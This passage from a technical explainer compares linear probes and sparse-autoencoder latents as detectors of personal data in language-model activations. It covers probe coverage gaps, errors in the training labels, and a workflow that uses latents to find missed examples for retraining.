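### A probe has gaps too

A probe learns from its labelled examples, so it can miss parts of the concept that they leave out. A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose that the activation for a passage of kind *i* is

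$$a = \alpha g + s_i$$

where *g* is a direction shared by all personal data, α is its strength, and *s*ᵢ is a direction specific to that kind. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and harmless passages average to zero. If kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the positive examples, the difference in means is α*g* plus each *s*ᵢ multiplied by its share. A passage of kind *i* then scores

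$$w \cdot a = \alpha^2 + p_i$$

For the invented personal-data collection used earlier, with α² = 0.1, the scores are:

| Kind of data | Share of examples | Score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Addresses | 25% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Phone numbers | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bank details | 10% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Passport numbers | 5% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Driving licences | none | 0.10 | 0.10 |

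With a threshold of 0.18, the probe misses every passport number, much as the split latents did. Balancing the examples fixes that but doesn't help with driving licences, which the developer never included. Logistic regression would handle passport numbers better, because training penalises it for each one it misses. Training never penalises it for missing driving licences, so with the usual penalty on large weights, it gives their direction no weight.

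A probe can detect kinds it wasn't trained on if they share a strong direction with the kinds it was trained on. If α² were 1, driving licences would score 1.0 and the probe would catch them without having seen one. The developer can check for a strong shared direction by leaving out one kind at a time, as described earlier for latents. Fomin's results suggest that poor generalisation is common, since the raw-activation probe did clearly worse on datasets it hadn't seen.

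A probe also learns the errors in its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but its activations often didn't match the labels. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labeled grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote differed from the label on about a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote much better than a probe on raw activations did.

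The SAE was trained without the labels, so its latent couldn't reproduce their errors. For a filter, this matters most when the errors are systematic. If annotators marked passport numbers in hotel bookings as harmless, a probe would learn not to flag them, and each miss would count as correct on a test set with the same labels.

### Using both

These strengths fit together if latents help to choose the training examples and a probe makes the decision:

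1. Train a probe on the existing labelled examples, using a score from every token.
2. List the latents that differ most between positive and harmless examples. If some respond to punctuation, formatting or the source of the text, add harmless examples with the same features.
3. Run the dictionary over unlabelled messages. Collect those where a latent related to the category fires but the probe's score is low, and have a person label them.
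4. Add these to the training set, train the probe again, and measure recall on each part with examples that nobody used a latent to find.

A latent that is a poor detector can still be very good at the third step. Suppose 200 of a million messages contain passport numbers, and the probe misses all 200. A latent fires on 80 of them and on 240 harmless messages, so its recall is 40% and its precision 25%. A reviewer who reads those 320 messages finds 80 new training examples. To find as many by reading at random, the reviewer would have to read about 400,000 messages. However, the 80 examples will share the latent's gaps. If it fires only on English text, the developer should write or translate examples in other languages before retraining the probe.

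There is decent evidence for the second step. In a task where classifiers had to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A probe on raw activations had learned the same cue. The team could also find the cue without an SAE, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest.

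Subhash and Josh still found latents considerably easier to use for this, because public tools already list what each one responds to. They also doubt that the method without an SAE would reveal the second or third most important cue. A probe combines all its evidence into one score, while latents separate it into parts that a person can check one by one.

Combining the two kinds of detector to make the decision has worked less well. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't find a combination that consistently beat raw-activation methods alone. In the biological weapons study, adding the residual classifier to latents only matched the performance of raw activations.

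Using the latents and the probe together, and flagging a message when either one flags it, helps only if they miss different cases. It also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and the errors don't overlap, the pair wrongly flags 0.2%. A fair comparison lowers the probe's threshold until the probe alone also wrongly flags 0.2%. If the probe then catches as many cases as the pair in every part of the concept, the latents add nothing to the decision.
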